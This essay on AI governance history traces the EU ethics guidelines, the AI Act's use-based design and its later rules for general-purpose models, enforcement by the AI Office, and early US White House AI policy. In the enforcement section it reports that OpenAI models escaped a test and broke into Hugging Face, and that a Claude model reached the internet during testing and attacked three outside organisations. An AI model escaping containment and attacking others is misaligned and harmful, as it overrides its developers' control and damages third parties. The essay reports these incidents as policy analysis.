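The state of the technology also supported the sceptics. In April 2019 the best language models could write a plausible page of text but do little else, and guidelines for companies building credit-scoring software did not obviously need a section on conscious machines. Even the draft placed its examples in "the very distant future", and Metzinger conceded that such scenarios were very unlikely. Häggström recalls that in 2020 the most respected forecast of transformative AI, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, had a median date three decades away.

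The weak point in this defence is that the draft's argument never depended on the danger being close or likely. Its supporters asked for a modest amount of research in case the sceptics were wrong, and the sceptics' timelines are not an argument against that. Floridi's charge of distraction would be, if long-term worries really drew effort away from present harms. Others have kept making that charge. CEPS (2024), a Brussels think tank, published a commentary accusing longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, of fixing on a superintelligence that may never exist. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, are milder. They say they take long-term risks seriously but argue that extreme positions on superintelligence weaken governance.

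### Two disputes with different culprits

Scholars who thought long-term risk was science fiction objected to the passage on it more strongly than companies did. Companies had little reason to fear the passage, because it would have banned nothing and it asked for research money, which some of them might have received. The usual account is that industry captured the ethics group and removed everything that worried it. That is probably right about the red lines, but it does not explain well what happened to the long-term passage.

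Without the industry members, the red lines might well have survived, but the long-term passage could still have ended up in the footnote. The affiliations of those involved support this. Bergmann, who helped write the red lines, worked for a company, and the two people who reportedly threatened to leave over general intelligence were academics.

Metzinger tended to treat the two disputes as one. In an April 2019 op-ed, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and complained that they ignored long-term risks. He also called them the best in the world on the subject, and his disappointment with them gives that praise some weight. By July 2021, in *Geist aus der Flasche*, an interview with the German university magazine Forschung & Lehre, he mainly blamed business representatives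 for smothering serious ethical proposals. He talked about weapons and university chairs, and did not mention general intelligence or his fellow ethicists.

The day after the guidelines came out, Häggström (2019) wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that he and Metzinger had worked together on text for the document near the end of the process, and that none of it got into the final version. He shared Metzinger's disappointment and suspicion of industry. His post is useful mainly as evidence that someone had offered the group alternative wording, so the members did not cut the passage for lack of a better draft. But Häggström wasn't a member, and he did not say who rejected the text.

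### Did the ethics debate hold up the law?

Metzinger accused both governments and companies of ethics washing. In April 2019, he urged universities to take the debate away from industry, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019).

Some facts fit the accusation. The expert group's second task was to recommend policies, including possible laws. Klöver and Fanta report that work on the laws stopped in November 2018 because the group feared it would not finish the guidelines in time. Pachl was to draft the recommendations with Bonefeld-Dahl, whose association saw little need for stricter rules. Member states were not in a hurry either. According to the Commission's blog post, when they met the group in January 2019, all parties agreed that the guidelines should not create barriers to innovation.

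But the delay was short. The group published its recommendations on 26 June 2019, calling for mandatory audits and oversight and asking the EU to explore binding rules on the "critical concerns". A group set up purely to prevent regulation would hardly have asked for such rules. Von der Leyen had promised a law within 100 days of taking office, but the Commission did not propose one for almost seventeen months.

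Floridi correctly predicted in May 2019 that the guidelines would help to inform EU legislation. The Commission wrote in its 2021 proposal that the requirements for high-risk systems came from the group's guidelines, and the European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024, a little under five years after the guidelines appeared. Some companies may have hoped that ethics would take the place of law, but it didn't.

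### Whether the footnote changed anything later

The guidelines' influence on the law makes the footnote seem more important. If officials based the Act's requirements on the seven in the guidelines, a strong passage on advanced AI might have made it into the Act too. What happened to the other critical concerns is a rough test of this.

How the guidelines treated a concern was evidently a poor predictor of how the Commission would treat it. Citizen scoring lost its status as a red line in the guidelines, but in 2021 the Commission proposed to ban governments from using it and to restrict live face recognition by the police. It also proposed requiring chatbots to disclose that they are machines, which had been the point of the concern about covert AI. The red lines that industry had got removed thus returned about two years later as proposed binding rules. The expert group kept autonomous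 weapons in its final text and backed the European Parliament's call for an international agreement on them, but the Commission excluded military AI from its proposal in a single sentence, as Metzinger complained.

The Commission's White Paper of February 2020, the main step between the guidelines and the proposal, supports the same conclusion. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna who was also in the group, reviewed it that April in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They liked several things in it, especially the plan to assess risky systems before companies could sell them in Europe. But they reported that the Commission had written the paper without direct input from the group, had not waited for its final results, and had not sent the members a copy. The Commission also ignored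 the group's proposal for 720 university chairs in AI ethics. They concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

They do not list long-term risk among the omissions. They objected mainly to the plan to regulate only particular sectors and to sort AI into high and low risk. They argued that attractive applications spread from one field to another, and that a system outside the high-risk sectors could do harm in some unexpected use. That warning applies well to general-purpose models, and it came from the ethics side a month before OpenAI described GPT-3.

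If the group had kept the December passage in full, the Commission would probably still have passed over it. The Commission passed over an expensive proposal that the group had endorsed and a weapons concern that the Parliament had backed by 566 votes to 47, whereas half the group disliked this passage. The passage also gave lawmakers little to work with, because it named no practice to forbid and no duty to impose. At most, it could plausibly have led to some research funding or an official assigned to monitor the most capable systems. Either might have been useful by 2022, but would have fallen well short of changing the law.

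The damage lasted partly because the EU group consulted the public only once. It published one draft of its guidelines and reached its compromise over general intelligence after the consultation had closed, so the public first saw the footnote in the finished text. NIST held several rounds of comment, which gave outsiders the chance to get the word "catastrophic" restored.

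## Lock-in: the EU AI Act's use-based design and the general-purpose model

The expert group's footnote probably mattered less than the European Commission's decision in April 2021 to base its proposed AI law on how AI systems are used. People who think the earlier work hindered governments treat this decision as the main example of lock-in, an early choice that later lawmakers could not easily undo. If they are right, the 2021 design should have delayed or distorted the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

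### Product safety for software

The Commission borrowed the EU's method for regulating toys, lifts and medical devices. A lift manufacturer decides what its lift is for and checks it against the safety requirements in the law, usually by following a technical standard from European standards bodies. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which lets it sell the lift in every member state. National inspectors look for unsafe lifts afterwards.

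The method suits the EU because much of its power to legislate comes from its authority over the single market. Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission lawyer who led the drafting, gave this reason in *Artificial intelligence in Europe* (2024), an interview with the Spanish business school IESE. He said the Commission wanted one set of rules so that AI products could circulate freely between member states and people could trust them.

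Under the proposal, officials would determine a system's intended purpose from its provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents, so a provider partly chose its system's risk level by how it described the system. Most of the duties applied to the high-risk level, one of four. The Commission listed high-risk uses in an annex under eight areas, including education, employment, policing and border control.

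The drafters knew that the list of high-risk uses would become outdated. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) describes AI as a "fast evolving family of technologies", and the proposal would have let the Commission add uses to the list without passing a new law. But the Commission could have added uses only within the list's eight areas, so it could not have used this power to cover a model that had no particular use.

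### A language model in a recruitment tool

Suppose a developer trains a large language model and sells access to it without stating a purpose. A small software firm uses the model to build a program that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and a public hospital buys the program to help hire nurses.

Under the 2021 text, the software firm would have had almost all the legal obligations. Recruitment was on the high-risk list, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page still gives CV-sorting software as an example. The firm would have had to manage risks, show that its training data were relevant and representative, keep documents and logs, allow for human oversight, test accuracy and declare that the product complied with the law. The model's developer would have had no obligations because it had not specified a purpose for the model.

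The firm could not have done all of this properly. It had never seen the model's training text, so it could not check whether that text mostly described nurses as women. It could test the finished program by submitting pairs of CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. But if the men's CVs scored lower, the firm might need the developer to retrain the model, and the developer had no duty to help.

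The adopted law, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), shares the duties out differently.

| | 2021 proposal | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Nothing, as long as it states no high-risk purpose | Since August 2025: technical documentation, information for the software firm, a copyright policy and a summary of the training material. More if the model carries systemic risk |
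| Software firm | All the high-risk duties, with no right to the developer's help | Much the same duties, from December 2027, with information from the developer |
| Public hospital | Follow the instructions, monitor the program and keep its logs | Similar duties, plus telling applicants about the program and assessing its effects on fundamental rights, from December 2027 |

The hospital might also skip the software firm and paste the CVs into an ordinary chatbot. Under the adopted Act, anyone who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, so the hospital would take on the software firm's duties. Many personnel departments will probably not realise this. The equivalent clause in the 2021 proposal covered only systems that were already high-risk.

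If somebody had used the same model to make a nerve agent, only that person would have been answerable under the 2021 text, and a criminal would have been unlikely to file a declaration of conformity.

### From the proposal to the first enforcement powers

The EU changed this design in stages, partly before ChatGPT and partly after it.

| Date | Step | Months after the proposal | Distance from ChatGPT's release |
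|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the law | 0 | 19 months before |
| August 2021 | Outside groups warn about general-purpose AI | 3½ | 16 months before |
| 29 November 2021 | Slovenian text in the Council | 7 | 12 months before |
| May 2022 | French text in the Council | 13 | 6½ months before |
| 6 December 2022 | Council agrees its position | 19½ | 6 days after |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament agrees its position | 26 | 6½ months after |
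| 9 December 2023 | Political deal | 31½ | 12 months after |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 | 32 months after |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 63 | 44 months after |

Risto Uuk heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that had also lobbied NIST about catastrophic risk. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026), he recalls that the institute and others told the Commission in August 2021 that its proposal did not address AI that cut across the high-risk categories.

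The Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, was the first institution to respond. Its presidency changes hands every six months, and each presidency redrafts the text. Uuk rightly calls the Slovenian presidency's draft the earliest hint that the use-based structure had a gap, but the Slovenian remedy was close to the opposite of what his institute wanted. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) would have written the gap into the Act by providing that putting a general-purpose system on the market did not by itself bring it under the law. Whoever gave the system a high-risk purpose would have counted as its provider.

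The French presidency reversed this in May 2022. Its draft would have required developers of general-purpose systems that others might put to a high-risk use to meet several of the high-risk requirements themselves. The Council kept the idea in its final position of December 2022, but left the details to a later Commission act, due within 18 months of the law's entry into force. It also exempted developers who in good faith ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions.

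All three drafts treated a general-purpose model as something that might be used to recruit staff or mark exams, and differed over who should be responsible for the paperwork in those cases. None of them dealt with dangers from the model's own abilities, such as the nerve agent in the example.

The Parliament broke with this approach in June 2023. Its text set separate rules for "foundation models". Before release, developers would have had to test for and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, whatever the model's intended use. Negotiators combined the two positions that December.

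### What the lawmakers added

The final law has two tiers for models, alongside the four levels for systems. As Uuk sets out, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the businesses that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of what it trained on. Developers who release a model under a free, open licence need only the copyright policy and the summary, unless the model carries systemic risk.

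Systemic risk means large-scale risk from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Developers of such models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The evaluation must include attacking the model as a hostile user would. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its front, mention biological and chemical weapons, offensive hacking, and models that depart from human intent or copy themselves.

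That list closely resembles the one in the G7 code of conduct of October 2023, and the recital refers to "international approaches". The G7 built its code on the OECD principles, so some of the Act's wording on catastrophic risk seems to come indirectly from the ethics work, even though the EU's own ethics guidelines contributed nothing on the subject.

To decide which models belong in the upper tier, lawmakers used computing power. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic sums a computer does. There is a common rule of thumb for estimating this number:

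operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one), two to process the token and four to learn from it. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and roughly 300 billion training tokens, therefore took 6 × 1.75×10^11 × 3×10^11, or about 3×10^23 operations, which is about a thirtieth of the Act's 10^25 threshold. A model with a trillion parameters trained on ten trillion tokens would take 6×10^25, six times the threshold.

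Mazzini told IESE that negotiators had to find a dividing line "very quickly", and that computing power was the only fairly clear criterion they had. President Biden's order, issued five weeks before the deal, was a key influence on them. The EU set its threshold ten times lower than the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. When the European Commission published *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), training a model that reached the EU threshold cost an estimated tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies had done so.

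In TVBS News' *AI rules too ambiguous, says architect of EU's AI Act*, the Taiwanese legal scholar Ho Chih-hsing asks what justifies placing GPT-4 above the threshold and GPT-3.5 below it. Computing power is a rough proxy, and it gets rougher as developers learn to train better models with less of it. The Commission can move the threshold, and it can also place a model in the upper tier on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. But these powers cover only general-purpose models. A small, specialised program for designing viruses could be more dangerous than a big chatbot, yet it would fall outside both the general-purpose and the high-risk rules unless somebody sold it for a listed use.

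The law leaves the practical detail to a Code of Practice, which the Commission's new AI Office arranged for independent experts to write. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part, and the code came out on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties applied. The code is voluntary. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the law, or show this some other way. More than twenty companies signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

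That chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and it is much closer to what advocates had wanted from NIST. Signatories with such models must assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. NIST, by contrast, had dropped its passage on deceptive and misaligned AI in 2024. Signatories must normally bring in outside evaluators, and they must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. Each company sets that level itself, as under NIST's framework, but the AI Office can now challenge it.

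### Mazzini's regrets and Uuk's defence

Mazzini and Uuk disagree about this history. Mazzini told TVBS News that without ChatGPT the chapter on general-purpose models "would never have existed". Uuk disputes the claim, often made by critics of the EU, that ChatGPT took the negotiators by surprise. He says ChatGPT did not reveal the problem but "made it politically impossible to ignore".

The Council's drafts support Uuk on the dates. They show that member states had been arguing about general-purpose systems for a year before ChatGPT, and Davies's rule for interviews is that written records are usually more reliable than memory. But Mazzini is speaking of the chapter on general-purpose models, and the drafts contained no rules for models as such, no provisions on systemic risk and no threshold. Those came after ChatGPT. Without ChatGPT, the EU would probably have adopted something like the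 Council's text of December 2022, which covered a model only as something used to build a high-risk product.

Both men have a stake in their own accounts. Uuk's institute issued the warning in 2021, and he helped shape the provisions he is defending. The institute also published the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful models, and Mazzini counts that letter among the causes of the rush. Mazzini wrote the original design and blames others for the additions.

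He also became more critical of the Act over time. When he spoke to IESE in June and July 2024, shortly before he left the Commission, he had doubts about the burden on small companies but thought the law gave Europe a first-mover advantage. In a September 2025 interview with the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung, quoted in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, he wanted the EU to stop the Act or change it substantially, and doubted whether anyone should regulate AI technology at all. He recalled "enormous time pressure" and apocalyptic scenarios in 2023, when every institution was keen to pass something before its mandate ended in spring 2024.

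Mazzini does not believe that use-based thinking hindered policy on catastrophe. He objects that lawmakers strayed from the original use-based design, whereas people worried about catastrophe object that they kept to it for too long. In Spence's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, based on an interview for a venture capital firm, Mazzini complains that some policymakers dwelt on "extreme, hypothetical risks" and that the Parliament and Council kept adding obligations. In the second part of the interview, he says that the law has become too complex, too broad and too rigid, and that he would now begin sector by sector, which would make the rules more dependent on use than they were in 2021.

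The rush also explains only some of what he dislikes. The blog post points out that the high-risk categories and the crowded system of authorities came before ChatGPT, so panic in 2023 can't have caused them.

### Who defended the use-based design

The companies that made general-purpose models liked the 2021 design. In September 2022 BSA, a trade association for software companies including Microsoft, led a joint industry statement against putting high-risk obligations on general-purpose AI. The same month, OpenAI sent officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. TIME published that paper in June 2023.

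The argument is reasonable for harms that arise in a particular setting, as in the recruitment case. The software firm knows that the tool will rank nurses, and the hospital knows which qualifications matter, while the developer knows neither. If the developer had to prepare for every possible use, it might have to write risk assessments for exam marking, asylum claims and lift maintenance before it could release anything. But the argument doesn't cover a model's ability to help make a nerve agent. That ability is the same wherever somebody uses the model, and the developer is by far the best placed to test for it.

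In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models and proposing codes of conduct instead. They argued that the Act was meant to regulate applications, not the technology. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. DigitalEurope, the lobby whose head had reportedly got the "red lines" removed from the ethics guidelines, backed the three governments in a joint statement with other industry associations.

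The 2021 design helped companies that wanted light rules for models in 2023. They could say they were defending the Commission's own risk-based approach against others who were trying to change it, without having to argue that the models were safe. Lock-in often works this way, with an early choice giving those who benefit from it a respectable argument for keeping it.

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, makes a more principled version of the case in a 2024 paper, *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. He supports risk-based regulation but thinks the Act falls short of it. He argues that risk depends on context, which a general-purpose model lacks because it has no fixed use. In his view, a category based on a model's properties, or on the computing power used to train it, therefore does not fit the logic of the rest of the law.

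Ebers is right that the two parts of the Act measure different things. Whether that is a fault depends on the meaning of risk. The new chapter does not belong in the Act if risk means the chance of harm in a given setting. If risk also covers harm that grows with a model's abilities across all settings, then the original four levels were incomplete and the chapter fills the gap. The threshold is a crude measure on either view, since the law presumes a model is dangerous based on the amount of computation used to train it and leaves the developer to argue otherwise.

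### How far the old design held lawmakers back

Nobody with a vote in the negotiations seems to have tried to replace the use-based tiers. The serious attempt to change the model chapter late in the negotiations came from governments that wanted to shrink it and rely more on the old design. The Act therefore layered new rules on the old ones by consent, since most lawmakers wanted both.

The design did slow the work before that. Twenty-two months passed between the warnings of August 2021 and the Parliament's text of June 2023, and the Council spent most of them trying to fit general-purpose models into the high-risk category. Some of the delay had other causes, since models were weak in 2021 and there was little public pressure. But three Council presidencies in a row started their drafts from the question of what a model might be used for, which suggests that the bill's use-based design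 shaped their approach.

However, the existing bill also saved time. The EU took 46 months to get from its White Paper on AI, in February 2020, to the deal of December 2023. If the Commission had started from nothing when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and worked at the same pace, it would have reached a deal in autumn 2026, almost three years later than it did. That is an upper limit on the time saved, since a short law for a few large companies should go faster, and the EU can move quickly, as it did in 2021 when it passed its Covid travel certificate in about three months. The bill still seems likely to have saved a year or more, because European elections interrupted all legislative work in 2024.

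China is a second case of a government extending rules it already had. Its regulators had required companies to register recommendation algorithms since March 2022, and rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated images, sound and text, took effect in January 2023. They published draft rules on generative AI that April, and the final version took effect on 15 August 2023, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. Providers of public services that could sway opinion had to pass a security assessment and enter their algorithms in the existing register. China had organised its rules by type of technology, so adding another type was simple, and its internet regulator did not have to negotiate with a parliament. But the new rules kept the purpose of the earlier ones as well as their procedure. They dealt mostly with what a chatbot might say to the public, and exempted models that companies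 did not offer to the public, so regulating quickly did not lead to attention to catastrophic risk.

### The standards route and the Code of Practice

The high-risk rules fell behind the model rules partly because they depended on harmonised standards, technical documents like the ones lift manufacturers follow. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed the deadline, and the lack of standards became a main argument for postponing the high-risk rules.

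The new dates are December 2027 for uses like recruitment, six years and seven months after the proposal, and August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts, more than seven years after it. Duties for general-purpose models began to apply 26 months after the Parliament first drafted a separate regime for them. Work on the Code of Practice began in earnest in September 2024 and finished in July 2025, about ten weeks late.

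The comparison is slightly unfair to the standards, which have to serve thousands of firms making everything from exam software to surgical robots, while the Code concerns a few dozen developers. National standards bodies also work by consensus, whereas the Code's independent chairs could listen to everyone and then decide. The Code also has less engineering detail than a standard would, and it leaves much of the hard work to the companies. Still, an office set up for the purpose, with a legal deadline and a small number of companies to deal with, worked several times faster than the standards process the Commission had chosen in 2021.

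Mazzini told Spence that smaller recruitment-software companies may struggle to meet the requirements without standards to follow. The hospital is also waiting for the final form for assessing effects on fundamental rights. The Commission published only a draft in November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). National authorities, which will enforce most of the high-risk rules, are behind as well. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

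The slowest part of the Act protects job applicants and borrowers from unfair software, which was the ethics camp's main concern.

### What enforcement has followed

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order changes, and take a model off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

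Three weeks later, the AI Office used the mildest of these powers, the request for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the first formal requests are dated 24 August and include extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler's law firm represents some of the recipients. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests cover cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies.

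Two accidents provided a harder test. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Both were roughly the kind of loss-of-control incident that developers are supposed to plan for under the Code. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

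OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office some documents, which the office judged insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The office asked both companies for more. Its general questions to developers of advanced models included whether they ran their models in environments the models could not escape. In November the Commission went back to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what they had changed since.

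It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, a question Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The law exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, and both break-outs happened during testing. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission cannot act. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

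The most serious effect of the 2021 design is that most of the Act applies only once a model reaches the market. Product-safety law can sensibly begin with the sale, because an unfinished lift in a factory endangers hardly anyone except the workers, and other laws protect them. A powerful model with a route to the internet can harm strangers before its developer has sold it to anyone. In 2023 lawmakers dropped intended purpose as the test for these models but kept the market as the starting point. This was not necessarily careless, since companies and universities had good reasons to want freedom to experiment. But a law drafted from the start around loss of control would probably not have exempted the laboratory, where a new model spends its first months and where both break-outs began.

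The Commission also has few staff for this work. Uuk counted more than 125 staff at the AI Office in July, but Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36. In an open letter in November, three non-profits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

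On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed to January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still studying the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after its powers began, the Commission had not fined a developer or opened a formal case under the rules for general-purpose models.

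## Delay: whether ethics work took attention away from general-purpose models

The EU was slow partly because its lawmakers tried to fit general-purpose models into a bill about uses of AI. Governments may also have been slow because the officials who might have studied these models were busy with present harms, such as biased hiring software. According to this "crowding out" argument, attention is limited, so the time and money a government spends on present harms reduce what it does about catastrophic risk.

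Ethics work can crowd out work on general-purpose models only if both need the same people, budget or political slot, such as a place on a minister's agenda, and the total is more or less fixed. A ministry might have ten AI specialists, with eight working on hiring software and face recognition and two following the most advanced models. If it would have employed ten specialists anyway, the ethics work kept up to eight people from following advanced models. But if ministers set up the team because of a scandal over hiring software, the two people following advanced models owe their jobs to the ethics work.

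The United States is a good test of the claim, because before ChatGPT the White House had people working on both AI ethics and the computing power behind large models.

### Two White House teams in the same week

On 4 October 2022, the White House science office published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Three days later, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the chips used to train advanced AI models and the technology for making them.

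Alondra Nelson led the science office's work on the Blueprint. The chip controls came from a small group of White House staff who worked on technology and national security. One of them was Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University professor who joined the White House in 2021 and became President Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023.

Buchanan gave his fullest account of this period in late 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He said he, Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins arrived convinced that computing power would decide how fast AI improved. They relied on "scaling laws", patterns researchers had found in how language models improve with more computing power and training data. A 2020 paper had described these patterns mathematically, and GPT-3 seemed to confirm them. The group spent 2021 and 2022 getting the controls through the government, with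 the support of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser.

Hindsight may have influenced this memory, but Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020, before he had a government record to defend, that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power.

Buchanan's account suggests that the two teams did little to crowd out each other's work. They had different people, and neither a white paper nor an export rule needed a large budget. Both came out in the same week, so neither project had to wait for the other. He recalled that Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine kept senior officials from caring about AI at the time. He may have been reluctant to blame colleagues, but a war plausibly took up more of Sullivan's time than a paper on algorithms.

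### What the Blueprint covers

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) followed a year of panels, listening sessions and written comments. It covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources and services. Nelson's team chose this scope because technical definitions of AI go out of date and because simple tools can do harm. The Blueprint therefore covers a crude scoring formula that helps a judge decide on bail as fully as it covers a neural network.

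None of the five principles mentions general-purpose models or catastrophic harm. The team illustrated unsafe systems with a hospital tool that missed sepsis and raised false alarms, a tracking device that stalkers used, a program that kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods, "nudification" apps, and cameras that cost delivery drivers their bonuses when other cars cut them off.

The guidance goes beyond these examples. Nelson's team wrote that nobody should design a system with a "reasonably foreseeable possibility of endangering your safety". They also wrote that developers should look for risks from deliberate misuse and be ready not to release a system. Independent evaluators, in their view, should get access to the release-ready version, and the developer should not be able to withdraw that access without a good reason. The American and British AI safety institutes later had to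 negotiate for this kind of access.

The advice on testing fits general-purpose models badly. It says that developers should test a system in conditions as close as possible to its real use, test again when those conditions change materially, and treat the performance of the people who do the job now as the minimum. A hospital can do this with a sepsis tool, but nobody can do it for every use of a chatbot. The human minimum is also unsuitable for dangerous abilities, because a model that was better than human experts at breaking into a power company's network would pass.

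The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) left defence and national security to the principles that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had already adopted, and stated that it was not government policy. When the administration announced the Blueprint, it called the accompanying agency actions "only a down payment". Officials were thus planning years of further work on automated decisions when ChatGPT came out.

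### Nobody's job

Separate teams handled ethics and security, which refutes the simplest version of crowding out, but they left a gap. The science office studied how AI systems affected Americans' rights, but not what the largest models might be able to do. The security group considered large models mainly as something China's military might use, and export rules don't require American companies to test their own models.

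Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the chip controls did not depend on any belief in artificial general intelligence. Officials justified them by pointing to the chips' use in nuclear weapons and codebreaking, among other things. In a December 2024 CSIS interview, *International AI Policy*, Gregory Allen asked him whether frontier models had been on his mind in 2022. Buchanan said he had not doubted their importance for a while, but would not say what others in the government had been thinking.

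The ethics side left the risks of models to security staff only in a loose sense. The Blueprint's exception covers the government's own security and defence work. It does not give security staff the job of assessing whether a private company's chatbot could help someone attack the public. No one seems to have had that job in 2021 and 2022, though NIST came closest with the voluntary framework it was drafting.

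Allen also challenged Buchanan with an earlier speaker's remark that the Blueprint and Biden's 2023 executive order read as if a different administration had written them from the one that wrote the October 2024 national security memorandum on AI. "It was written by the same people", Buchanan replied, and he thought the documents were consistent. He said the Blueprint set out a broad aspiration, the order made part of it concrete, and the memorandum applied AI to national security. If people saw a tension, he thought it was because they disagreed about whether safety slows technology down. He believed it speeds technology up, as safety standards had once let trains run faster.

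The reply fits the order and the memorandum better than the Blueprint, which Buchanan credited to Nelson and her team a few sentences later. He said one group of officials had written about rights while another worked on chips. Only in October 2023 did his team combine rights and security, in an executive order that covered hiring, housing, health care and public safety.

Ethics and security did not get in each other's way in the promises that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. As Buchanan described them in Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* in June 2024, the companies agreed to test their models for security threats and for bias and discrimination. They also agreed to publish reports on their models, sometimes called model cards, which he described as a big idea from civil society. AI ethics researchers had proposed model cards a few years earlier, partly to show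 whether a system worked equally well for different groups of people. Companies now use them to report tests of whether their models can help with biological weapons.

### NIST, where one programme did both jobs

The strongest American evidence that ethics work took attention away from catastrophic risk comes from NIST, where both drew on the same small AI programme, which was short of money. In March 2022 NIST published a long paper on bias in AI. That same month it released the first full draft of its risk framework, which left out the concept paper's passage on catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues suspected at the time that NIST lacked the resources to write detailed guidance on catastrophic risk.

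But a shortage of staff cannot explain why the passage disappeared. It was already written, so leaving it out saved no time, and the Berkeley group was drafting more text for free. The shortage better explains why the 2023 framework had no detailed guidance on catastrophic risk. If the shortage was the only reason, it delayed that guidance by about 18 months, the time between the framework and the Generative AI Profile of July 2024. The actual delay was probably shorter, since NIST would still have had to hold workshops and take comments.

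### Weak evidence and missing demand

Two other explanations for the delay do not involve ethics work. One is that the evidence was weak. Buchanan said the group's beliefs about computing power were not "proven in any meaningful way back then". In 2021, an official who wanted companies to test whether their models could help with biological weapons would have had to rely on a forecast.

The chip controls were adopted on the same weak evidence about the future of AI, but they had a second justification. Allen pointed out that Chinese procurement records showed the military using American chips, including in its nuclear weapons work. Buchanan agreed that these facts were indisputable and said they were "kind of all you need". A policy on catastrophic risk from American models had no justification apart from the forecasts about AI.

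The other explanation is that no one with power was asking for such a policy. In Hendrix (2024), *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, Arati Prabhakar, who took over the science office in October 2022, says that AI "took the world by storm" in 2023 and only then became a very significant priority for the president and vice president. But in the same month as that conversation, Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that AI had been a priority "since 2021".

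Prabhakar and Buchanan were probably talking about different people. AI mattered to a few staff members from 2021 and to the president from 2023. Prabhakar arrived too late to witness most of the earlier period, while Buchanan was there but had an interest in showing foresight. He later recalled that not many people cared about AI when he arrived, which fits Prabhakar's account better than it fits his own 2024 remark.

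Later events also support the demand explanation. The White House called in the companies' chief executives in May 2023, announced their promises in July and had an executive order ready by October. Britain set up its taskforce within months of ministers wanting one. The supply of government attention grew, so ethics work did not have to shrink to make room for frontier models. Buchanan estimates that the US administration hired more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build its ability to deal with AI.

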